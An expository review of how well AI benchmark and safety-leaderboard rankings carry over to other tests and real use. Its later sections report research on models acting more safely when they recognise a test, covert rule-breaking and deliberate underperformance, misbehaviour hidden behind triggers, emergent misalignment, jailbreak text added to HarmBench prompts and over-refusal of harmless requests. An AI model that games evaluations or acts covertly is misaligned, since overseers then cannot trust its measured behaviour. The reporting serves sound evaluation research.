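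The forecasts were weaker on new benchmarks, where leaderboard readers would most want them, than on familiar tasks. The figure fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o and from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to their 20 benchmarks, which have too few very hard questions and miss some combinations of demands. They expect more varied questions to close the gap, but have not yet shown this.

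The profiles may explain less than they seem to. The figures in the table compare questions within one model, so a forecast can score well by identifying hard questions, many of which are hard for every model. A good forecast therefore does not show that the profile captures how one model differs from another. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set, so the results give little support to the claim that there are 18 separate abilities.

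These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Peer review does not replace replication, which would require another team to apply the rubrics to newer models and benchmarks and make its forecasts before testing the models.

### Why fixed ratings would help results accumulate

A rubric rating depends only on the question, whereas a difficulty estimate under item response theory can change with the set of models that answered the question. A problem rated as demanding level 4 reasoning today should therefore keep that rating when much stronger models arrive, and a profile measured in 2025 should remain comparable with one measured in 2030.

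Rating each question's demands on a common set of scales would also let researchers combine questions from different benchmarks, or find out what a benchmark measures before running any model on it. Zhou and colleagues examined benchmarks this way and found that a civil service exam presented as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. In three benchmarks of reasoning about time, the questions varied little in how much of that skill they required, so the benchmarks could hardly distinguish good models from better ones.

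Some ratings may shift if evaluators replace the language model that applies the rubrics, so they would need to keep the old model or have both models rate the same questions. Ratings for unusualness can also become outdated, because an unusual question becomes common once people have copied it across the web. Evaluators will also need to extend the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10, for questions that the current one rates "5 or above", which would leave the older ratings unchanged.

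### Commonsense scores and later tasks

It is harder to use scores on one test to predict how models rank on another. To do this for four popular tests of common sense, including WinoGrande and HellaSwag, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 open models on the tests, a revised version of each, and eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and tracking a character's false beliefs.

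Models' ranks on a commonsense test differed from their ranks on a later task by an average of 5.65 to 7.26 places, depending on the test and scoring method. If n models were ranked at random, the expected difference would be (n² − 1)/(3n), or about 7.7 places for 23 models. The commonsense rankings therefore predicted the later rankings only a little better than a random order would. Typically, about one of the top three models on a commonsense test was also in the top three on the later task.

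The correlations behind this average vary widely between tasks. The ranking of models on WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking on the false-belief task. Commonsense scores also predicted results well on TRIP, where models judge whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. On a test of implied meaning, several correlations were negative, so models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse.

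Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether adding commonsense scores improves on a baseline forecast made from a model's size and its scores on three tests unrelated to common sense. They fitted a formula to five families of models and used it to forecast results for the sixth. For false beliefs, the baseline did worse than guessing the average, but adding commonsense scores raised the share of variation explained to 48%. For TRIP, the share rose from 4% to 45%. For sarcasm and for a small test of social and emotional inference, every forecast was worse than guessing the average.

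These results contradict a blanket claim that scores predict nothing new, but they also weaken the case that the tests measure the skills they are named after. If a test of social common sense measures a distinct social skill, it should predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones. Yet across all the pairs, tests and tasks from the same area agreed less than those from different areas. This matches one of the sceptics' predictions, that tests of the same property would agree no better than other tests.

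Repairing the tests did not improve their predictions either. Three of the four revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The fourth, WinoWhat, rewords WinoGrande's questions, and its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35. Either the rewording damaged the questions or WinoGrande's correlation with that task depended partly on how its questions were phrased. A cleaner benchmark may be useful for other reasons, but its makers still need to test whether it predicts performance on other tasks better.

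### Cases where the order held

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) reports a much better result for software that sorts and searches library documents. The SHELF collection contains 62,899 documents that language models wrote on request, each with a subject from the Library of Congress classification. Bommarito ranked 24 small models on it, including two simple word-counting methods, and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on two collections of real text: passages from Project Gutenberg books and records from university library catalogues.

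The four kinds of task were assigning a subject, searching, grouping documents and judging pairs. Bommarito wrote down beforehand that success would require a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a margin of error that excluded zero, on at least three of the four tasks and against both collections. All eight comparisons passed, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.95.

This is the kind of claim Meehl wanted, because the results could have refuted it. The test was slightly easier than it looks, because Bommarito already knew the outcome for assigning subjects when he set the rule, and the four tasks reuse the same documents and labels, so their results are not independent. Agreement also fell when he left out the three weakest models, though the lowest correlation was still 0.66.

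The scores themselves did not predict scores on the other collections. A word-counting classifier trained on SHELF documents scored 0.88 out of 1 on other SHELF documents, 0.41 on the catalogue records and 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages. The machine-written text was only part of the reason, since a classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on the catalogue records. A library could use SHELF to decide which model to try first, but not to estimate how many books that model would misfile.

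In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked whether translated tests can replace local ones. They ranked 29 models on machine translations of MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They then checked whether the translated score improved a forecast that already used the model's size and its reading skill in each language.

| Local test | Questions | Agreement in order (Kendall) | Does the translated score add to the forecast? |
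|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 545 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Lithuanian exams | 534 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 3,600 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 0.82 | Uncertain |
| Estonian exams from a second source | 224 | 0.72 | Uncertain |
| Facts about Sweden | 1,292 | 0.51 | No clear sign |

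A coefficient of 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs of models were ranked in the same order on both tests, and 0.51 means about 75%. In the first three rows, the same five models led both tests.

The last column matters because strong models do well on almost everything. For the Estonian school exams, model size and reading skill explained 95% of the variation in scores, and the translated test added only about two percentage points. For the Danish tests, the translated test added less than one percentage point, although the two model rankings had a correlation of 0.82. A benchmark's rankings can therefore correlate highly with those from another test even when the benchmark adds little to predictions of scores on that test.

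### Why the studies differ

Part of the answer could be the range of models, since agreement falls when they are similar in strength. If two tests correlate at R across all models, and a smaller group has only a fraction u of the full spread on the first test, the expected correlation within that group is

R × u / √(1 − R² + R² × u²)

If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.9 across the full set falls to 0.57 within a group whose spread is a third of the whole. Bommarito saw something similar with rankings on two SHELF tasks. Their correlation was 0.45 when only nine models had finished, all of them small, and 0.82 once all 24 had finished, though an estimate from nine models is very uncertain.

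Gevers and Daelemans may have found so much less agreement than Thellmann and colleagues because they used fewer questions. The later tasks in their commonsense study had between 31 and about 200 questions, while the local tests in the translation study had between 224 and 3,600. The range of model sizes cannot explain the difference, because both studies included models from about a billion parameters to more than 70 billion.

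Short tests weaken the correlation between scores even when the underlying abilities are perfectly correlated. On 31 questions, a model that should score 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100, and noise adds another 81. An error-free test of the other ability would then correlate with this one at only √(100/181), or 0.74.

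Length does not explain every result. The false-belief task and the task on unstated assumptions were similar in length, with about 190 and 200 questions, but only the false-belief task correlated strongly with commonsense scores. The test of facts about Sweden was one of the longest in its study and showed the least agreement with its translated counterpart. In these cases, similarity between the tasks seems to matter more. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that the two well-predicted tasks were close to the commonsense tests in both content and form, since they also require choosing the option that fits a described situation. MMLU shares much content with a school exam but little with a list of Swedish personalities and events.

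The Swedish test was also the only one that required free-form instead of multiple-choice answers, so Thellmann and colleagues cannot tell whether the subject or the format caused the low agreement. The commonsense study avoids differences in format by counting the option a model rates as most probable as its answer, instead of letting it write one, but this makes the test less like ordinary use.

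### Whether ability estimates carry over better

Some of the noise in a ranking comes from averaging, which counts a badly worded question as much as an informative one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in November 2025) compares plain accuracy with ability estimates based on the logistic formula from the previous section, extended to allow for lucky guesses. It uses the records of more than 3,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

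Their system, ATLAS, works like an exam that adjusts to the candidate:

1. It starts with a question of medium difficulty.
2. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability.
3. It works out which remaining questions would reveal most about a model of that ability, and picks at random from the best five.
4. It stops when the estimate is precise enough, after at least 30 questions and at most 500.

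A question reveals little about a model that is almost certain to get it right or wrong. By skipping such questions, ATLAS came close to the estimate from all 5,600 HellaSwag questions while using an average of only 41 of them.

Ability estimates can also separate models that tie on accuracy. Two models each solved 83.3% of WinoGrande, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first had solved more of the hard questions. When Li and colleagues ranked models by ability, between 23% and 31% moved more than ten places, though that is a small change in a list of thousands.

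The more important question is whether the new order transfers better. These are the rank correlations between related tests:

| Pair of tests | By accuracy | By ability |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics | 0.504 | 0.738 |
| MMLU's college chemistry and school chemistry | 0.439 | 0.904 |

Both gains are large, but two pairs are too few for a general conclusion, and three of the four tests cover school-level material. The method also gives more weight to questions that separate generally strong models from weak ones, which could make any two tests agree better, even tests of different subjects. To find out whether the estimates capture chemistry in particular, researchers would have to check whether agreement rises more between two chemistry tests than between a chemistry test and a test of another subject, such as law.

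When Li and colleagues split each of five benchmarks into random halves, ability rankings from the two halves agreed better than accuracy rankings did on every benchmark, but the gains were much smaller. The largest was on WinoGrande, where agreement rose from 0.943 to 0.981. Ability estimates therefore seem to help most where accuracy predicts poorly.

Li and colleagues also tested whether question difficulties learned from some models still work for others. On ARC, a science test, they withheld 321 models with a distinctive design, and the average error in estimated ability rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. When they learned the difficulties from models released before May 2024 and applied them to later ones, the error rose to 0.126. That 50% increase within one leaderboard's lifetime is a reason to recalibrate regularly. Fixed demand ratings would avoid this problem, but none of these studies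 compared the two methods on the same forecasts.

### From tests to useful work

There is much less evidence on whether scores predict how well models do useful work. Gevers and Daelemans, citing a 2026 survey by Sheikhi and colleagues, say that relatively little is known about how academic benchmark scores relate to practical usefulness. Thellmann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on medical benchmarks by Alaa and colleagues as showing that high scores do not predict real-world performance. Thellmann and colleagues' own local tests include licensing exams for doctors and pharmacists, but passing these exams does not show that a model can treat patients.

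Of these studies, SHELF comes closest to testing real work, because it includes 4,924 records from the catalogues of Harvard, Columbia and Princeton. Models that ranked well on artificial documents also tended to rank well at assigning subjects to these records. The result covers only small models and one part of a cataloguer's job, and no cataloguer has judged whether the models' errors matter.

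There also isn't always a single right answer to compare a model's headings with. Bommarito cites an analysis of 465,187 books in which different cataloguers agreed on at least one main subject heading for 93.3% of the books, but assigned exactly the same headings to only 39.4%. A model whose headings differ from the catalogue's may be wrong, or its headings may be ones that another librarian would accept.

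The top-scoring model may not be the best choice for a library. The leading model on SHELF's subject task scored 0.889, while a word-counting method scored 0.869 and processed documents 19 times as fast on ordinary hardware. A library with a million records and no graphics processors might reasonably prefer the word-counting method, but a ranking by score alone would not show its speed advantage.

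In software, a direct check would be to have project maintainers review code that has passed automated tests, without knowing which model wrote it. FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to build maintainers' judgement into the benchmark. To validate such a benchmark, researchers would still need real maintainers' decisions on the work of several models.

Comparing two models by how often maintainers accept their changes requires a large sample. Suppose maintainers would accept 35% of one model's changes and 30% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, they would need to review about 1,370 changes from each model, or somewhat fewer if both models attempted the same tasks. At half an hour per review, one comparison would take nearly 1,400 hours of skilled work. Maintainers may also disagree, so at least some of the changes would need a second reviewer.

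## Rankings of safety-relevant properties

Public leaderboards also rank models on safety-relevant properties, such as refusing to help with crimes, telling the truth and treating groups of people alike. These rankings have the same problems as capability rankings, as well as several others.

### Why safety is harder to rank than skill

A few successes are good evidence that a model has a capability. Most safety questions are about what a model tends to do, and a refusal during a test is weaker evidence of that, because the same model may comply when someone rewords the request.

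Rare failures can matter more than a model's average score. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests for harmful help. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused all but one, a request for an email persuading strangers to hand over money.

A model that passes a test of 100 requests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, an evaluator would need about 30,000 requests without a failure. If one model fails once in 10,000 requests and another fails twice, both will get perfect scores on a test of 100 requests 97% of the time.

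People who want harmful help don't stop at the first refusal. Suppose a model resists each of 16 kinds of attack 95% of the time, and the attacks succeed independently. At least one attack will then work on 56% of requests, even though the model's average score is 95%.

People also often disagree about the desired answer. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. One request that Kaiyom and colleagues describe as harmful comes from someone who has lost their truck keys and asks how to start the truck without them. A model loses marks for helping, though many truck owners would want the help. Answer keys for mathematics tests also contain errors, but mathematicians can usually agree on the corrections.

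### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary benchmarks miss. Their title is their name for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread.
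2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, using the weights that captured as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%).
3. They calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near that level is about as closely related to capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.4 low.

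| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Refuses harmful requests despite added text meant to break its safeguards | −0.28 |
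| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that this correlation is stronger for tests of moral knowledge than for tests of propensity, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

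On the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation between scores and capability depends on the type of question. In some questions, the text doesn't reveal which of two people committed an act, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Scores on these correlated with capability at −0.37. In others, the text gives the answer, and scores correlated with capability at 0.77 because these questions mainly test reading. BBQ includes the second kind for comparison, but developers such as Google DeepMind have reported scores on it as a safety result.

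The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, an estimate of 0.33 is compatible with anything from about −0.06 to 0.64. WMDP scores have a strong negative correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing because a developer can't raise the score by making the model more capable. But a ranking of models on WMDP is still largely a capability ranking in reverse.

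### How a model can rise without becoming safer

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70% sure should be right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. In a simplified form that considers only the model's chosen answers, it is the sum of two terms:

average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

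where accuracy is the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. Here are two invented models that each state the same confidence every time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 85% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy term | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0575 |

A model that is not perfectly calibrated can get a better Brier score than one that is, because the score also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models in "Safetywashing", rankings by Brier score on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.20 for a measure based only on the score's calibration term.

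Evaluators can control for capability by choosing a measure that doesn't depend on it. If no such measure exists, they can compare each model's score with the score its capability predicts. Suppose models as capable as A typically score 60 on a truthfulness test and models as capable as B typically score 80. If A scores 66 and B scores 78, B leads by 12 points, but A is six points above expectation and B is two below. To test a safety technique, researchers can measure one model before and after applying it. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep using such controls, because later researchers have dropped similar ones before.

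One could reasonably reply that some safety properties improve with capability. Someone who needs true answers should choose B, since its answers are true more often, whatever the reason. The adjusted ranking is useful for finding out whose safety work achieved more than general progress would have. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models will probably do better on any property validly measured by a benchmark correlated with capability. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. They also point out that a more capable model can be both more truthful and more useful to a weapon-maker, so total risk may not fall.

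More recent measurements give a mixed picture. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, placed models on scales built from the results of nine reference models. On a question of average difficulty for those models, a model at 0 succeeds half the time and a model at 1 succeeds 73% of the time. Two of the models they tested were Microsoft's phi-4 and a version with further training in reasoning:

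| | phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | −0.83 | 0.37 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 1.35 | 3.13 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2.19 | 1.78 |
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | −0.25 | −1.18 |

The reasoning version followed instructions better and gave in less often to users who pressed a false claim, but it was slightly worse at refusing harmful requests and much worse at answering harmless ones. The sycophancy result goes against the 2024 negative correlation, though it comes from one pair of models and a different test. A single capability correction for "safety" would miss that some of these properties improved while others worsened.

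### Three public rankings

HELM Safety began in November 2024 to give prominent models the same safety tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. HELM Safety averages scores on five benchmarks: BBQ, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, XSTest and a collection of attacks that people had tried on Anthropic's models. BBQ has fixed answers, but for the other four, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B graded each response, and the score is the mean of their grades.

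HELM Safety ranked 24 models at launch, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried that model as a judge, it graded only 73% of one weak model's answers to HarmBench. The tendency to refuse that raised its rank also made it a poor judge, because it often would not grade harmful text.

They then repeated HarmBench on nine models after adding text, meaningless to people, that attackers use to break safeguards. Scores fell by an average of 26%, and the order changed:

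| Model | Plain requests | With added text | Change in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 1st to 1st |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 2nd to 4th |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | 3rd to 6th |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 4th to 2nd |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 | 6th to 3rd |

The two rankings of all nine models have a rank correlation of 0.77. The models ranked third to sixth on the harder version scored within three points of one another, so their exact order means little. But GPT-4o mini went from five points behind GPT-4 Turbo to 16 points ahead, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

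HELM Safety's coverage has since grown, then stopped growing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a page of data from version 1.17.0, lists 81 models and labels the test as saturated. Its companion pages *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* do the same, so at least four of the five components no longer separate the best models. According to the HarmBench page, HELM gives models the harmful requests directly, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to them.

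According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. Models released later, such as GPT-6 Astra, therefore do not appear on them. The old results remain useful for research because each model's response to each question is public.

AIR-Bench, also from the HELM project, covers categories of risk drawn from regulations and from developers' own policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives its October 2025 scores for eight developers' models, where 1 is the best possible. The table shows the average over four categories and two of those categories:

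| Model | Average | System and operational risks | Content safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Capability can hardly explain the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, two leading models whose versions date from within a month of each other. The average weights all four categories equally, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 would lead if system and operational risks had a weight below about 12%.

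MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that evaluators send prompts to a system, and specialised models check the responses for violations of a written standard. The system then gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, both on a five-point scale. Grades are relative to a reference set of available models. Within the scope of the test, a system rated "Good" is no riskier than the reference, but it isn't necessarily free of risk.

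Relative grades are easy to read but hard to compare over time. Suppose a system and the reference models each break the standard in 2% of their responses. If a later edition uses reference models that break it in only 0.5%, the same system will look four times as bad as the reference, even though it hasn't changed.

These rankings agree more on broad groups of models than on exact ranks. In all four AIR-Bench categories, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hold the top two places, and GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 the bottom three. The rank correlation between the two categories in the table is 0.83. AILuminate's grades can only roughly support or contradict such groupings, because systems with different violation rates can share a grade.

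### When a model recognises the test

A language model that behaves better when it is being tested can have a clean safety record that reveals little about how it usually behaves. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Extra training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%.

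However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiments show that recognising a safety test can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

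A comparison between two models breaks down when one recognises tests more often than the other. If a model recognises a share q of the test, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

q × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

With invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test it recognises | 80% | 20% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises a test | 1% | 1% |
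| Misbehaviour when it does not | 10% | 6% |
| Measured misbehaviour | 2.8% | 5.0% |

Model A ranks as safer than Model B, but it misbehaves more often in use, where neither model treats the situation as a test. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, capability can also raise their safety rank in this way.

Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test isn't enough to fix the comparison, because the model may recognise a test without saying so, and the questions it doesn't recognise as tests may differ from the rest in other ways. Evaluators learn more by changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the question the same, as in the two experiments above. However, outsiders rarely have the access to closed models that this requires.

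Safety training can also make models behave better in tests than in use. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some remedies for misbehaviour only hid it. The models passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a particular context triggered them.

### How stable the rankings are

In a November 2026 study, Domingues and colleagues carefully tested whether a safety ranking holds when conditions change. The study concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave outside that task. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to recommend violence to people who had asked about other subjects.

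The team trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause this effect, such as wrong medical advice. They then tested the models on questions from outside each dataset's subject, covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behaviour they calculated

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 10% to 55% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. Ministral-3-14B was the most susceptible model with an average of 0.57, followed by Llama-3.3-70B with 0.31. Four models fell between 0.20 and 0.24, Gemma-4-31B had 0.08 and Qwen3.8-27B had almost zero. Size showed no clear relation to susceptibility.

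Each dataset gave its own ranking of the eight models, and the average pairwise correlation between these rankings was 0.80. The lowest correlation, between the mathematics and medical datasets, was 0.33. Leaving out any one dataset gave an overall ranking that correlated with the original at 0.905 or more. Changing the thresholds for what counted as coherent or misaligned gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.976 or more.

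The average correlation of 0.80 is good evidence that Ministral is more susceptible than Gemma-4-31B, but weak evidence about the order of the middle four models, because the models at the ends are so far apart. If the top two and bottom two always kept their places and the middle four came out in random order each time, the expected correlation with the original ranking would still be 0.88. The team also trained each model only once on each dataset, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

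A May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues checked stability in a different way. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, places a model on a scale by finding questions it succeeds on about half the time. Nine reference models each attempted every question 40 times, and the results set each question's difficulty. When the team removed one reference model and recalculated, the order of the questions stayed almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.978. The removed model's position moved by at most 0.08 on the scale.

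Placing new models was harder. The team tested five models from other families on four properties, and seven of the 20 results fell outside the range of the reference models. On sycophancy, a quick version of the test that chose questions adaptively ranked Falcon-H1R-7B first at 2.40 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus second at 1.78, but on the full set of questions Phi-4-reasoning-plus led with 3.13 to Falcon's 2.47. The method can extend the scale's range by generating new questions near the model's level, but this does not remove biases in the AI models that write and grade many of the questions.

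### Stable but wrong

A stable safety ranking can still measure the wrong thing. Readers can see how in unusual detail in the emergent misalignment study, because its team published so many checks.

Two AI judges graded the responses and ranked the eight models in the same order. But when Domingues and colleagues compared the judges with human labels, agreement on deception was only 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both figures are rough, because each is based on at most a few dozen responses labelled by one person. The judges could agree with each other and still share a mistaken idea of deception. Deception also rose more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets.

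The ranking measures how much a model changes after harmful training, so someone looking for an honest chatbot would misread it. Gemma-4-31B ranked as the second most resistant model, but before any of the harmful training it gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception questions, the highest rate of the eight models. The measured size of the change also depends on the formula. Ministral had the largest rise in deception as a share of the possible increase, but only the third largest in percentage points.

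Qwen3.8-27B was the most resistant model, with a score of almost zero, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual design may explain this result. The training method adjusts only some parts of a network, and 48 of the model's 64 layers contain a component that the method leaves unchanged. The model might prove as susceptible as the others if someone trained all of it, and repeating the experiment with more datasets wouldn't test that possibility.

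A model that refused every request would rank first for refusals every time it was tested. Falcon-H1R-7B partly resembles such a model. Of the five new models that Wang and colleagues tested, it ranked highest for refusing harmful requests (3.60) and lowest for answering harmless ones that look harmful (−2.20). On questions of average difficulty, these scores mean it would refuse about 97% of the harmful requests but answer only 10% of the harmless ones. It kept both ranks when the team added nearly 50 questions at its level to each test.

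## Proposed designs for rankings whose results can be combined

Researchers have proposed changes to almost every step of running a leaderboard, from how evaluators record a run to how operators announce a winner. Some already work at scale, while others are only recommendations. A few conflict with each other. For example, an operator who publishes every answer cannot easily keep the questions secret.

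### Records that keep the conditions with the score

Complete records let outsiders reproduce a result and see whether two results are comparable. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a shared format for such records and maintain a public collection, which by May 2026 covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record describes one run in five blocks:

1. Source: who produced the result, and whether that was the developer or an independent party.
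2. Model: which version it was, and which provider or software ran it.
3. Configuration: settings such as temperature and the limit on answer length.
4. Results: the scores, what range they can take, whether higher is better, and how uncertain they are.
5. Individual answers (optional): each question, the model's output and its score.

The results block also has to include an exact definition of the number. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts a text. The same predictions from Llama 2 7B give a perplexity of 5.47 if the software averages over word fragments and 8.79 if it averages over whole words.

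Different harnesses can produce conflicting results. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in Stanford's HELM harness and 48.8 in lm-eval. *Every Eval Ever* keeps both results, each with its harness named, and leaves users to decide whether they are comparable. Nobody may edit a record after it enters the collection. Contributors add a correction as a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. Researchers can therefore repeat an earlier analysis on the same data. However, users have to deal with duplicates themselves.

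The harness can even decide which of two models ranks higher. These are scores from the collection for CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

To find out whether the records help explain failed reproductions, Batzner and colleagues reran three open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with the official ones. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three used a product-matching test. Both versions had 1,000 questions with the same numbering but no questions in common, because a newer version of a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows before a random draw. In another case, a model scored zero for reasoning in the official record because every answer was blank. The model had begun each answer with a line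 break, which the software treated as the end, but this would have looked like poor reasoning from the average scores alone.

The format works, but most records in it are incomplete. More than 98% of the runs have no record of which platform ran the model. The collection deliberately includes partial records, because a strict standard would exclude most existing results.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, turn such records into warnings for readers. Their site draws on *Every Eval Ever* and other sources, and answers four questions about a result:

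| Signal | Question | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record give the settings needed for a rerun? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one |
| Completeness | How much of the benchmark's documentation exists? | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the listed items |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Only one party had reported 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark |
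| Comparability | Do scores from different sources agree? | 51.9% of 181 groups with several sources differed by more than a 5% threshold |

The last figure probably includes some chance differences, since the threshold is the same for short and long tests. The first figure may count settings as missing when a paper gives them somewhere the collecting software did not look. Among the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

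The cards also link a score to the exact test behind it. For example, they show that GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on "MATH" comes from one section of a smaller version of that benchmark. Reuel and colleagues do not grade developers or penalise them for gaps. People they interviewed liked the cards, but it is too early to know whether showing the gaps will lead anyone to fill them.

### Releasing every answer

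*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every published score should come with the questions, the test conditions and each model's answers. Outsiders could then correct a marking error, link two tests or challenge the claim that a benchmark measures a particular skill. To show that such releases are practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

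In one analysis, the researchers grouped questions from bAbI Task 15, a test of basic deduction, by which models answered them correctly. A typical question says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The answer word should not matter if the test measures only deduction, so the scores partly reflect which animals a model tends to name, which an average would not show.

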